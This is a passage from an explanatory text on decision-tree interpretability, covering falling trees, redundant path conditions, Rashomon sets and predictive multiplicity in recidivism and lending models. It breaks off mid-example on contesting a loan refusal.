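In the court example, the average risk for all 400 people is 16.25%. It rises to 25% for the 200 with an earlier arrest and to 40% for the 100 who are also under 25. With λ = 100, the estimate for this last group is

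16.25 + 8.75/1.25 + 15/1.5 = 33.25%.

If the second split had involved ten people instead of 200, the method would have divided the split's 15 points by 11 and added 1.4.

Shrinkage keeps every interaction in the tree but weakens it. Here the interaction contrast falls from 25 percentage points to about 17. This is sensible if the interaction might be noise, but if it is real and λ is too large, the tree will underestimate it.

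The reader follows the same path as before, but the estimate in a leaf is no longer the share of past cases there that had the outcome. If 40 of the 100 people in the leaf reoffended and the model gives 33%, someone has to explain the difference.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree makes a different trade, giving up most of a tree's branches for speed. Each question allows an immediate decision on at least one of its answers, so three questions make at most four leaves. Green and Mehr (1997) used one at a Michigan hospital to decide which patients with a suspected heart attack needed the coronary care unit:

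```
Change in the ST segment of the heart tracing?
├── yes: coronary care unit
└── no:  Is chest pain the main complaint?
         ├── no:  ordinary bed
         └── yes: Any of several other warning signs?
                  ├── yes: coronary care unit
                  └── no:  ordinary bed
```

A linear score can make exactly the same decisions as this tree, even though the two look very different. The score would add four points for the ST change, subtract two if chest pain is not the main complaint, and add one if any other warning sign is present. Patients with a total of at least one would go to the coronary care unit. Those with the ST change always total at least two. Without it, patients whose main complaint is not chest pain total at most minus one, and the rest total one if they have another warning sign and zero if they don't.

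The same method works for any fast-and-frugal tree whose questions each test one yes/no factor, as long as each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones. Such a tree therefore can't express any decision rule that a linear score can't, such as exclusive or. Its advantage is that the doctor can often stop after one question, without collecting the remaining facts or doing any arithmetic.

### Falling trees

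Someone with limited time usually wants to find the most dangerous cases first. A falling rule list is a series of if-then rules ordered from highest to lowest risk, so the first rule picks out the people at highest risk. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to branching trees. Whenever a split has a leaf on one side and further questions on the other, the risk in that leaf must be at least as high as in every leaf below those questions.

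The pruned court tree from earlier breaks this rule. It puts everyone without an earlier arrest in a leaf with a risk of 7.5%, and only then uses age to find the group with a risk of 40%. The full tree with four leaves follows the rule because both sides of its first split are split again.

Falling trees can represent the same interactions as other trees, including the exclusive or, but sometimes need extra leaves. The designer also sets a penalty for each split that leads to further questions on both sides, so a high penalty produces a list and a low one allows more branches. The reader still follows one path, where earlier leaves have a higher risk than later ones. This order doesn't hold across different branches, so an early exit doesn't always mean high risk.

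The program that finds these trees minimises the share of people it classifies wrongly, plus the branching penalty. Like the optimal trees described earlier, these trees can therefore fail to separate people with a 10% risk from people with a 40% risk, because both groups get the prediction "no".

Babbar and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets against trees whose only penalty was for the number of leaves. These are four of the results, averaged over all the near-best trees that each program found:

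| Dataset | Error: falling / ordinary | Share of positive cases missed: falling / ordinary | Questions per positive case: falling / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (NIJ) | 30.5% / 30.4% | 12.6% / 15.4% | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 33.1% / 33.0% | 37.9% / 38.8% | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Credit (FICO) | 29.6% / 29.6% | 35.1% / 35.3% | 2.9 / 2.1 |
| Heart disease | 22.3% / 20.3% | 19.8% / 23.7% | 2.7 / 3.3 |

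On most of the 21 datasets, falling trees needed fewer questions to reach a decision about people who had the outcome, which is their main purpose, but they needed more for reoffending and credit. They missed fewer positive cases in all four rows, though the difference was only slight in the COMPAS and FICO data. Allowing branches also reduced the error on the COMPAS data, from 34.9% for falling rule lists to 33.1% for falling trees.

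## How far does the path through a tree explain a decision, and can people follow it?

A short path saves a doctor or judge time and can also serve as an explanation. A path explanation gives all the conditions on the path as the reason for a prediction. For the 22-year-old in the court example, the explanation is "earlier arrest, under 25, 40%".

The main argument for using the path as an explanation is that the tree computes its prediction by following that path. Explanations of neural networks often come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the network. Anyone who has the tree and the facts about a person can follow the path by hand and get exactly the tree's prediction. The path also shows which combination of facts applied to that person.

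The explanation of a linear score is a list of points. For the 22-year-old, it is "under 25, one point; earlier arrest, one point; 19%". This list is also the full computation, but it makes different questions easy to answer than a path through a tree does.

| Question | Path | List of points |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts affected her result? | Earlier arrest and age | Every factor in the score, including those worth zero points to her |
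| Who else gets the same estimate? | People under 25 with an earlier arrest | Anyone with two points, from any combination |
| How much did her age count? | 30 percentage points, but only a comparison with the next leaf shows this | One point, as for everyone under 25 |
| What if the arrest record is wrong? | Follow the other branch, to 10% | Subtract a point, which gives 10% |

In a larger tree, the last question can be much harder to answer because the other branch may require facts that nobody has recorded. A score, by contrast, uses the same facts for everyone.

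### Conditions that make no difference

A path can also contain conditions that are not part of the reason for the result. Marshall illustrates this with a tree for finding people who may have undiagnosed diabetes, in which a leaf counts as high risk if more than 5% of the people in it have it.

```
Over 45?
├── no:  Obese?
│        ├── no:  low risk
│        └── yes: Sedentary?
│                 ├── no:  low risk
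│                 └── yes: high risk
└── yes: Obese?
         ├── yes: high risk
         └── no:  Hypertensive?
                  ├── yes: high risk
                  └── no:  Glucose intolerant?
                           ├── no:  low risk
                           └── yes: high risk
```

A 50-year-old woman who has hypertension and is not obese reaches a high-risk leaf by the path "over 45, not obese, hypertensive". Being over 45 and hypertensive is enough to put her at high risk, because if she were obese, she would have reached a high-risk leaf one question earlier. But the path includes "not obese", which makes it look as if not being obese raised her risk.

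With A for age over 45, O for obese, S for sedentary, H for hypertensive and G for glucose intolerant, the four high-risk paths are

AO, or (not A)OS, or A(not O)H, or A(not O)(not H)G.

People over 45 with hypertension are at high risk on the first path if they are obese and on the third if they are not, so the two paths together cover everyone with A and H. The same reasoning shortens the other paths, and the whole rule becomes

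AO or OS or AH or AG.

Every condition in this version is a risk factor that the person has, so nobody is at high risk for being slim or young.

The low-risk paths have the same problem. A 60-year-old with none of the other risk factors follows the path "over 45, not obese, not hypertensive, not glucose intolerant". Being over 45 does not explain the low risk, since the other three conditions give the same result at any age. In total, five of the seven paths in this tree contain at least one unnecessary condition.

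Marshall also examined a tree for predicting tooth decay in children. Five of its seven high-risk paths grow from a branch based on earlier decay in the permanent teeth. That condition is unnecessary on all five, although its presence in so many paths makes it look important. Even the simplified rule is not easy to believe, because being over 6.7 years old counts towards high risk in some combinations and being younger counts towards it in others.

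### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, turned this observation into a general theory. Let f(x) be the category that a tree assigns to a person with facts x, and let v be the facts of the person whose result needs explaining. A set S of those facts is a sufficient reason if

f(x) = f(v) for every possible x that agrees with v on S.

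S is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any fact from it would break this guarantee. One example for the 50-year-old woman is "over 45 and hypertensive".

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change could alter the prediction. For conditions on a path, both kinds of explanation come from comparing the path with every path that leads to a different category. The woman's path conflicts with each of the three low-risk paths in at least one condition:

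| Low-risk path | Where her path conflicts with it |
|---|---|
| 45 or under, not obese | Age |
| 45 or under, obese, not sedentary | Age, obesity |
| Over 45, not obese, not hypertensive, not glucose intolerant | Hypertension |

A sufficient reason has to rule out all three low-risk paths, so it must include at least one conflict from each row. Her age rules out the first two and her hypertension rules out the third. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets in the right-hand column, age alone and hypertension alone. The set with both age and obesity is not minimal, because it contains the set with age alone.

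The definition needs the word "could" because the woman's path ended before the question about glucose intolerance. Without hypertension, she would be at low risk only if she were not glucose intolerant either.

A computer can find a minimal sufficient reason by removing the conditions on the path one at a time and restoring any whose removal makes a path to a different category possible. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of factors. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the unnecessary conditions for a tree made by one program and 0.29 seconds for a tree made by another. Contrastive explanations are also quick to list, since a path has at most one for each path to a different category. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, but the explanation only has to be free of unnecessary conditions.

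### How often paths are too long

For some rules, every tree, even the smallest, has a path much longer than a sufficient reason for the decision. Suppose people are at high risk if they have at least one of ten factors. A tree has to check the factors one by one, and whatever the order, someone who has only the last factor follows a path with nine "no" answers and one "yes". The "yes" alone is a sufficient reason. With m factors, the path has m conditions where one would do, so there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the reason it contains.

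Izza and colleagues also measured redundancy in trees grown on 67 public datasets. They grew some of the trees with Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, and limited these to six levels. They grew the others with ITI, an older program, and these were deeper.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with an unnecessary condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible combinations of facts that lead to such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

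The problem is worst in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 questions, although five or six facts were enough to guarantee the result.

Optimal trees also have paths with unnecessary conditions. In four published trees from GOSDT and the related program OSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths had such a condition. GOSDT's tree for the Monk 2 problem, one of the four, had five such paths out of nine, and CART's larger tree for the same problem had ten out of 16. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, and every one contains at least one such path.

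They conclude that if being interpretable means having short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. Much of the argument depends on that definition. A path with an unnecessary condition still leads to the correct result, and a reader can check it without looking at the rest of the tree. To check a minimal sufficient reason, the reader has to examine every other branch or trust a program that has done so.

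The results also apply only to trees that predict categories, not probabilities. If the diabetes tree reported the share of people with diabetes in each leaf, obese and non-obese people with hypertension would probably have different shares, and obesity would be part of the reason for each. In the four-leaf court tree, both conditions on the path to 40% are necessary, because changing either one gives 10%. Much of the redundancy therefore appears only when a designer converts risks into "high" and "low".

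### A short path can also mislead

A path with no unnecessary conditions can still give the wrong idea of what would change the result. Suppose a 50-year-old man is obese, sedentary and hypertensive, but not glucose intolerant. His path is "over 45, obese", and neither condition alone guarantees a high-risk classification. He might infer that losing weight would move him out of the high-risk group, but he would then follow the path "over 45, not obese, hypertensive" and still be classified as high risk.

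Three minimal sufficient reasons apply to him (AO, OS and AH), and his path contains only one of them. At his age, he would reach a low-risk leaf only if he were neither obese nor hypertensive. A contrastive explanation based on all his facts would include both conditions, so it would be more useful to him than the path.

Paths can also obscure a simple relationship between two numbers. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, a 2026 paper, warns that a traceable path is not necessarily a useful explanation. Its example is a diagonal boundary, where the category depends on which of two numbers is larger. Suppose a lender's data show that people default when their debts exceed their income. A linear score can express this exactly by subtracting income from debts. A standard tree compares each number with fixed thresholds, so it has to approximate the diagonal with many small steps.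 An applicant might be told "income between 40,000 and 45,000, debts above 42,500", but not that the decision depends on whether debts exceed income. The paper describes such rules as "as informative to a human as the weights in a Neural Network". If someone thinks of using the ratio of debts to income, the lender can avoid the problem by giving it to the tree as a factor.

### Different paths to the same predictions

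Two trees can make identical predictions for everyone and still give people different explanations. Suppose a court flags people who are under 25 and have an earlier arrest. Either question can come first:

```
Tree 1                              Tree 2
Earlier arrest?                     Under 25?
├── no:  no flag                    ├── no:  no flag
└── yes: Under 25?                  └── yes: Earlier arrest?
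         ├── no:  no flag                    ├── no:  no flag
         └── yes: flag                       └── yes: flag
```

A 30-year-old with no earlier arrest gets the explanation "no earlier arrest" from the first tree and "25 or over" from the second. Both are minimal sufficient reasons, and which one he receives depends only on the arbitrary order of the questions.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence. It is common among near-best trees. In their data on reoffending, only about one in six of these trees made a distinct set of predictions.

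The order of the questions also matters when a fact is missing. If the court can't find the 30-year-old's arrest record, a clerk using the first tree can't get past the first question. With the second tree, the clerk knows at once that there is no flag.

The order of the questions can also change which factor looks more important. A common measure of a factor's importance is the total amount its splits lower the impurity. On the court records from earlier, the first split in either tree lowers it by 0.0077 and the second by 0.0113. Age seems about one and a half times as important as an earlier arrest in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. Someone who assumes that the top question matters most would make the opposite mistake and rank the first factor higher in each tree.

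McTavish and colleagues remove the order of the checks by rewriting a tree as two lists of minimal sufficient reasons, one for each prediction. In the court example, people are flagged if they are under 25 and have an earlier arrest, and not flagged if they are 25 or over or have no earlier arrest. The two trees, which check age and arrests in different orders, produce the same lists. A clerk can also use the lists when some facts are missing, as long as the known facts settle the result. The shortest list may leave out some sufficient reasons, so McTavish and colleagues also describe a longer version that includes them all.

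Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept that equivalent trees are common but criticise this way of detecting them. They prove that for some trees its time and memory requirements grow exponentially with tree size. They also note that a rule can have several equally short lists. Unless the program always chooses among them in the same way, it may produce different lists for two equivalent trees and wrongly report that the trees differ.

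Their alternative algorithms avoid the exponential growth. Two trees differ only if the same person could get one prediction from the first and another from the second, so a fast test can compare every path in one tree with every path in the other. For two trees with nine leaves each, this takes 81 comparisons. The difference in speed matters little for trees small enough to read, and McTavish and colleagues expect their own method to be efficient for those trees.

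### Running a model by hand

These results describe what a path contains, but people also have to be able to use an explanation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) considered a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked out the yes/no result of a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, then gave the new result after one input had changed, without redoing the whole calculation on the page. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

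| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed case | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Participants did best with the tree on both tasks, but it was compared with a regression that took much more work than a score with whole-number points and a conversion table. For the regression, they had to multiply negative numbers by decimals such as −0.26, add up the results and put the total into an exponential formula. The inputs also had names such as "a" and "b", so participants could not use knowledge of the subject. Even with a tree, more than a third of them got at least one of the two answers wrong, and accuracy fell as paths became longer.

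Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of path length more directly in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They gave 69 people 98 questions about trees of different shapes, measured their speed and accuracy, and asked how difficult the questions were. Some tasks were to classify a case or explain a classification. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer had the most influence on difficulty. The total number of leaves is the more common measure of a tree's complexity, but a short path through a large tree may be easy to follow. This finding is also a practical reason to remove unnecessary conditions from long paths.

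### Trees, tables, rules and weights

People sometimes understand a tree's rule more easily in another format. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. It compared trees with written rules and with decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. Business students with no experience with these formats classified cases, checked statements about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with the tables. Checking statements and judging equivalence require a view of the whole model, and a path shows only one part of it.

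The most detailed comparison of trees with weights is by Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. They explained each network to participants with either a tree of two or three levels or a list of three or six weights, and showed a further group a mixture of the two. The 340 participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases, they tried to alter the output by changing one fact.

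These were the clear differences between the two formats:

| Task | Data | Correct with tree | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The tree helped more with the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. But people found trees hard to remember. On both datasets, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% once it was out of view, while people with weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. In an earlier study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud. With a tree, the students had to recall each factor and threshold in the right order, and a mistake could send them down the wrong branch. With weights, many ignored the numbers and remembered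 only which factors pushed the result up or down.

This matters for someone like a doctor who uses a model daily without looking at it, but it matters much less for a person who has their own path on paper. The participants were also better prepared than the general public, because Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test.

People may do much better when the task is smaller. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw loan and fraud models as a formula that multiplies factors, as a short rule or in one of two points formats. In every format, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Finance and risk staff preferred the rule in 57% of assessments and a points format in 29%, while AI researchers preferred a points format in 72% and the rule in 18%.

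### Working out what to change

In the wine experiment, people who tried to change the output succeeded less than half the time with either format, and only about a quarter with a tree. The think-aloud study suggests why. Some students changed the fact in the first question and others changed the fact in the last question before the leaf, but neither strategy is reliable. In the diabetes tree, for example, the 50-year-old man who stops being obese crosses the last threshold on his path but ends up in another high-risk leaf. Other students repeated a change they had tried on an earlier case.

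The tree in this experiment also only approximated a neural network, matching its predictions in 90% of cases. A participant could therefore make a change that altered the tree's prediction but not the network's, which counted as a failure. If the tree were the actual model, people would probably succeed more often. They would still have to find the right change themselves, although a program can list the contrastive explanations in a fraction of a second.

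### Noticing when a model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who understand a model notice its mistakes more easily. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model appeared to use either two or eight factors, but its predictions for the apartments were the same in every version.

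In the first experiment, each person saw ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones, such as a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. The model's prices for the unusual apartments were far off. People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good advice more closely than others did. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. A second experiment with lower prices had similar results.

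The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd features of the apartment. Two later results fit this explanation. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among people who saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual.

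These models were all linear regressions, so a short path might distract people less than a list of weights. But a path doesn't show that a case is unusual either. In the court tree, a 22-year-old with one earlier arrest and a 22-year-old with thirty follow the same path and get the same estimate of 40%. A court could ask the judge to record an estimate before seeing the tree's, and have a separate program flag people who differ greatly from the others in their leaf.

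## If many different trees fit equally well, which one should govern a decision?

Trees that fit the records equally well can differ in their predictions as well as in the order of their questions. A tiny change in the data can determine which of these trees the software produces.

### One arrest, two trees

Suppose 66 of the 400 people in the court records had a new arrest, one more than before, and a clerk could enter the extra arrest under either of two similar names. One name belongs to a 30-year-old with an earlier arrest and the other to a 20-year-old without one.

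| | Extra arrest goes to the 30-year-old | Extra arrest goes to the 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease in impurity from splitting on earlier arrest | 0.0081 | 0.0072 |
| Decrease in impurity from splitting on age | 0.0072 | 0.0081 |
| First split | Earlier arrest | Under 25 |

After pruning with the same penalty as before, CART produces the left tree in the first case and the right tree in the second:

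```
Earlier arrest?                  Under 25?
├── no:  7.5%                    ├── no:  7.5%
└── yes: Under 25?               └── yes: Earlier arrest?
         ├── no:  11%                     ├── no:  11%
         └── yes: 40%                     └── yes: 40%
```

The 30-year-old has a risk of 11% in the left tree and 7.5% in the right one, and the 20-year-old has the reverse. If the court flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, the left tree flags everyone with an earlier arrest and the right tree flags everyone under 25. Entering one arrest under a different name therefore changes the category of 200 of the 400 people.

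This happens because CART takes the best first split, even if it is only slightly better than the next best, and then looks for every later split within the groups that the first one created. In a larger tree, the later splits can be completely different. Optimal trees can also change abruptly if two trees have nearly the same total.

On these records, the clerk's choice has much less effect on a logistic regression without a product term. The choice only determines which factor gets a weight of 1.52 and which gets 1.43. Nobody's estimated risk changes by more than about one percentage point, and the court flags the same 300 people either way.

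The weights of a linear score can shift further if two factors nearly always occur together, such as earlier arrests and earlier convictions. Few people have one without the other, so there is little evidence for how to divide the points between them. A score fitted to one sample might give two points to arrests and none to convictions, and a score fitted to another might do the opposite. But most people have both or neither, so their totals are the same under either score. Scores limited to a few factors or to whole-number points can change more suddenly, because a factor may drop out.

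### Listing the good trees

Instead of accepting whichever tree the software happens to produce, a designer can list all the good ones. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose performance is within a stated margin of the best one. Its name comes from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. For trees, the usual measure of performance, Obj(T), is the total that GOSDT minimises: the share of people that tree T misclassifies, plus λ for each leaf. If T* is the tree with the lowest total, the Rashomon set is

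R = {T of depth at most d : Obj(T) ≤ Obj(T*) + ε}.

Suppose the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 32% of people, and λ is 0.01. Its objective is then 0.36. With a margin ε of 0.02, another tree with four leaves can misclassify up to 34%, and one with six leaves can misclassify up to 32%. (Some papers define the margin as a percentage of the best objective instead.)

In 2022, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* introduced TreeFARMS, the first method for listing the whole Rashomon set for trees with few leaves. It uses branch and bound and dynamic programming, like the search for a single optimal tree, but it discards a partly built tree only if no completed version could fall within the margin.

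Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that ten factors and a depth of four can give more than 10¹² trees. Their method lists the best trees first, so a user can stop after, say, a thousand. For each possible split, it keeps a sorted list of candidate subtrees for each side. If the two best left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination totals 0.20, the next 0.42 and the third 0.50. The method computes further subtrees only when it needs them. It is up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS.

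*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, a method that saves more time by accepting a list of trees that may be incomplete. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds a good but not necessarily optimal subtree below it, and drops the split if the result falls outside the margin. This can discard a split that a better subtree would have kept within the margin, but in tests PRAXIS regularly recovered almost the whole set. Its running time per listed tree grows polynomially with the number of factors and the depth, while the worst case for TreeFARMS and SORTeD is exponential.

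### Thousands of trees for one dataset

McTavish and colleagues counted the near-best trees for COMPAS, a standard dataset for testing models of reoffending. It covers 6,907 people and records whether police arrested them again within two years. With a maximum depth of three, a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 0.02, TreeFARMS found an average of 12,785 trees over five versions of the training data. Many of these had a last split with the same prediction on both sides, and removing those trees left 3,913. Counting trees with identical predictions only once left 2,135.

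A theorem in the TreeFARMS paper shows that when some people are removed from the data, the new best tree is still in the original Rashomon set as long as the margin is at least twice the share of people removed. A margin of 0.02 therefore covers the loss of any 1% of people. The thousands of COMPAS trees include every tree that would have been best if some 1% of the people had been missing.

*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the Rashomon set of well-fitting trees also grows as errors in the recorded outcomes become more common. Such errors are likely in data on reoffending, because police don't detect every crime.

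### Who gets conflicting predictions?

If another tree fits the records just as well and would not have flagged the 20-year-old, the path "under 25, no earlier arrest" explains how the court's tree reached its result, but not why the court used that tree. A court that applies one tree to everyone still treats people with the same recorded facts alike. But its choice of tree is arbitrary, and how much that matters depends on how many people's results would change under another tree. In the MacArthur study, the predictions of two trees with nearly the same AUC had a correlation of only 0.52.

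*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures ambiguity and discrepancy among models that fit about equally well. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the designer switched to one other model. For linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best error on COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. So linear scores are also open to the objection, even though their weights respond more smoothly to small changes in the data.

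The conflicts affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

For trees, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found an ambiguity of 52% on COMPAS data. Their margin of 0.05 was wider than McTavish's and let in more than two million trees. Ambiguity can only rise as the list grows, and it counts a person even if just one of those two million trees gives a different result. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also calculate a conflict ratio for each person,

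min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that predict "no" and "yes". It is zero if all the models give the same prediction and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. Because trees with identical predictions count separately, a rule that can be written as many different trees has more influence on the ratio.

Near-best models can disagree even when they report probabilities instead of categories. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), 35.3% of risk estimates for breast cancer varied by at least 20% across near-best models. Switching to any single alternative model changed at most 3.6% of the estimates by that much.

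The most reassuring result comes from Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, a risk model that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built new points scores from records of about 17,500 releases to predict whether a person would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. They collected 78 scores with nearly the same accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. The points for many factors varied widely across scores, yet two randomly chosen scores gave the same prediction for 91% of people. About 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78, and most of the others were close to the cut-off.

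Accuracy alone does not guarantee so much agreement. If many models each misclassify 30% of people and their errors are spread evenly, 30% of the models are wrong about each person. Two models picked at random give that person different predictions with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, so they agree only 58% of the time. Singh and Castillo prove that this even spread is the worst case for agreement. Their own scores agreed far more often because the scores tended to be wrong about the same people.

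### Choosing for fairness, robustness or ease of use

The records don't determine which of these trees should govern, so a designer can choose one for another stated reason with little loss of accuracy. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* tests this approach for small trees on seven measures of qualities such as fairness, stability, robustness and privacy. The set of well-fitting trees almost always contained one that did at least as well on a given quality as methods designed specifically for it.

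However, that study judged each quality separately, as Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The fairest tree may not be the most robust, so someone still has to decide which quality matters more.

Hsu and colleagues study the whole set of near-best trees. A single short tree is easy to manipulate. If a lender's decision depends on whether an applicant has three credit cards, for example, applicants who learn this can cancel one. The lender could then switch to another near-best tree that relies on different facts, without training a new model. In tests on COMPAS data, more varied collections of trees protected better against manipulated inputs, but they also let an outsider reconstruct the training data more accurately. A court that published its whole Rashomon set to show that it had chosen fairly could therefore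 expose information about the people in its records.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that requiring fairness between groups can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have had the opposite effect, by excluding models that would have given conflicting predictions. A designer who adds a fairness requirement should therefore measure the conflicts again.

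Ease of use is a simpler reason to prefer one tree. A court might choose the tree that needs the fewest facts, or one that avoids facts that are often missing. It could even choose a tree for each case. McTavish and colleagues removed facts at random from their test data. Even with more than half of the facts missing, at least one near-best tree could still classify most people. But if a clerk uses whichever tree works with the available records, two people with the same history may get different results because one has less complete records.

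Choosing a tree openly makes the choice less arbitrary only if the designer commits to the reason before seeing whom each tree would flag. Otherwise, the designer can choose the result first and then find a reason that favours it.

### Letting experts reject trees

Experts can also remove trees that make no sense, such as one that predicts lower risk for people with more prior arrests. Babbar and colleagues point out that this is slow when software returns only one model, because each objection requires another round of modelling. With a complete list, the designer can search for trees that meet the new requirement.

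Nobody can read 2,135 trees, let alone 10¹², so in practice experts have to express their objections as rules that a program can apply. Reading only the top-ranked trees doesn't solve this, because the best thousand may be minor variations on one idea.

Singh and Castillo built such rules into their scores, so that signs of progress in rehabilitation could never raise the estimated risk. Their scores were about as accurate as boosted trees under the same rules. But an expert's intuition can also be wrong, and if the trees fit the records equally well, there is little in the records to correct it.

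### Giving people the lowest estimate

Singh and Castillo propose using all 78 scores and giving each prisoner the lowest of the resulting risk estimates. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner is then flagged only if all 78 scores would flag them. The table shows the results for 1,881 people released in 2019.

| | Single scores (average of ten) | Lowest of 78 scores |
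|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| People who did not return to prison but were flagged | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| People who returned to prison but were not flagged | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The policy wrongly flags far fewer people, but it misses nearly twice as many of those who return to prison. If the two error rates count equally, it is hardly better than a single score. Much of its effect may therefore be similar to that of raising the cut-off.

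One advantage over a majority vote is that each prisoner's estimate still comes from a single readable score. The same policy could work with trees, but its leniency would depend on how many trees were on the list. With two million trees, one lenient tree would be enough to clear someone, so the choice of margin would largely determine whom the court flags.

### Sending disputed cases to a person

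Another option is to use one tree for most people and have a human review cases where the trees' predictions conflict. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) says such conflicts may indicate an inherently difficult case. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for people with a high conflict ratio. A court doesn't need the full list of trees to find these cases. On COMPAS data, 500 trees trained on varied samples and settings gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, close to the 52% from the full set.

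But a court can't give special attention to half of its cases, so it has to set a minimum conflict ratio for review that is high enough not to overwhelm the reviewers. It can also use the conflicts to decide which past cases' outcomes to investigate first. Nguyen and colleagues use this approach to choose which cases to label, and each new outcome helps rule out some of the competing trees.

Human review doesn't remove the arbitrariness if reviewers follow the score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested for this in college admissions by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw. If applicants do better when the reviewer sees the more favourable score, the choice of model is still affecting the decision.

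Reviewing disputed cases also misses people whom every model gets wrong. In Catalonia, all 78 scores flagged about 370 people who did not return to prison (the 27.8% in the table). None of them would have gone to review, because all the scores agreed.

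## What can an affected person trace and contest when the model is a tree?

A person whom every good model flags can't point to a disagreement between models, so they have to challenge the decision itself. Their chance of success depends partly on the model and partly on the people who use it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relation in which a decision-maker has to explain and justify a decision, others can ask questions and judge the answers, and the decision-maker may face consequences. A readable model helps with the explanation, but it can't make anyone answer a question or correct a mistake.

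Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision, its inputs or its rule and have it corrected. The person needs different information depending on whether they argue that a fact was wrong, that someone misapplied the rule to correct facts, that the rule is unjustified, or that a generally reasonable rule should not cover their case.

### One refusal, two models

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan. According to its records, she missed a payment in the past year, has been in her job for eight months and spends 45% of her income on debt payments. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is at least 15%.

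In one version of the example, the lender uses a points score that adds two points for a missed payment in the past year, one for less than a year in the current job, and one for debt payments above 40% of income.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 4% | 7% | 11% | 17% | 26% |

She has four points, so her estimated risk is 26%. In the other version, the lender uses a tree:

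```
Missed payment in the past year?
├── no:  Debt payments above 40% of income?
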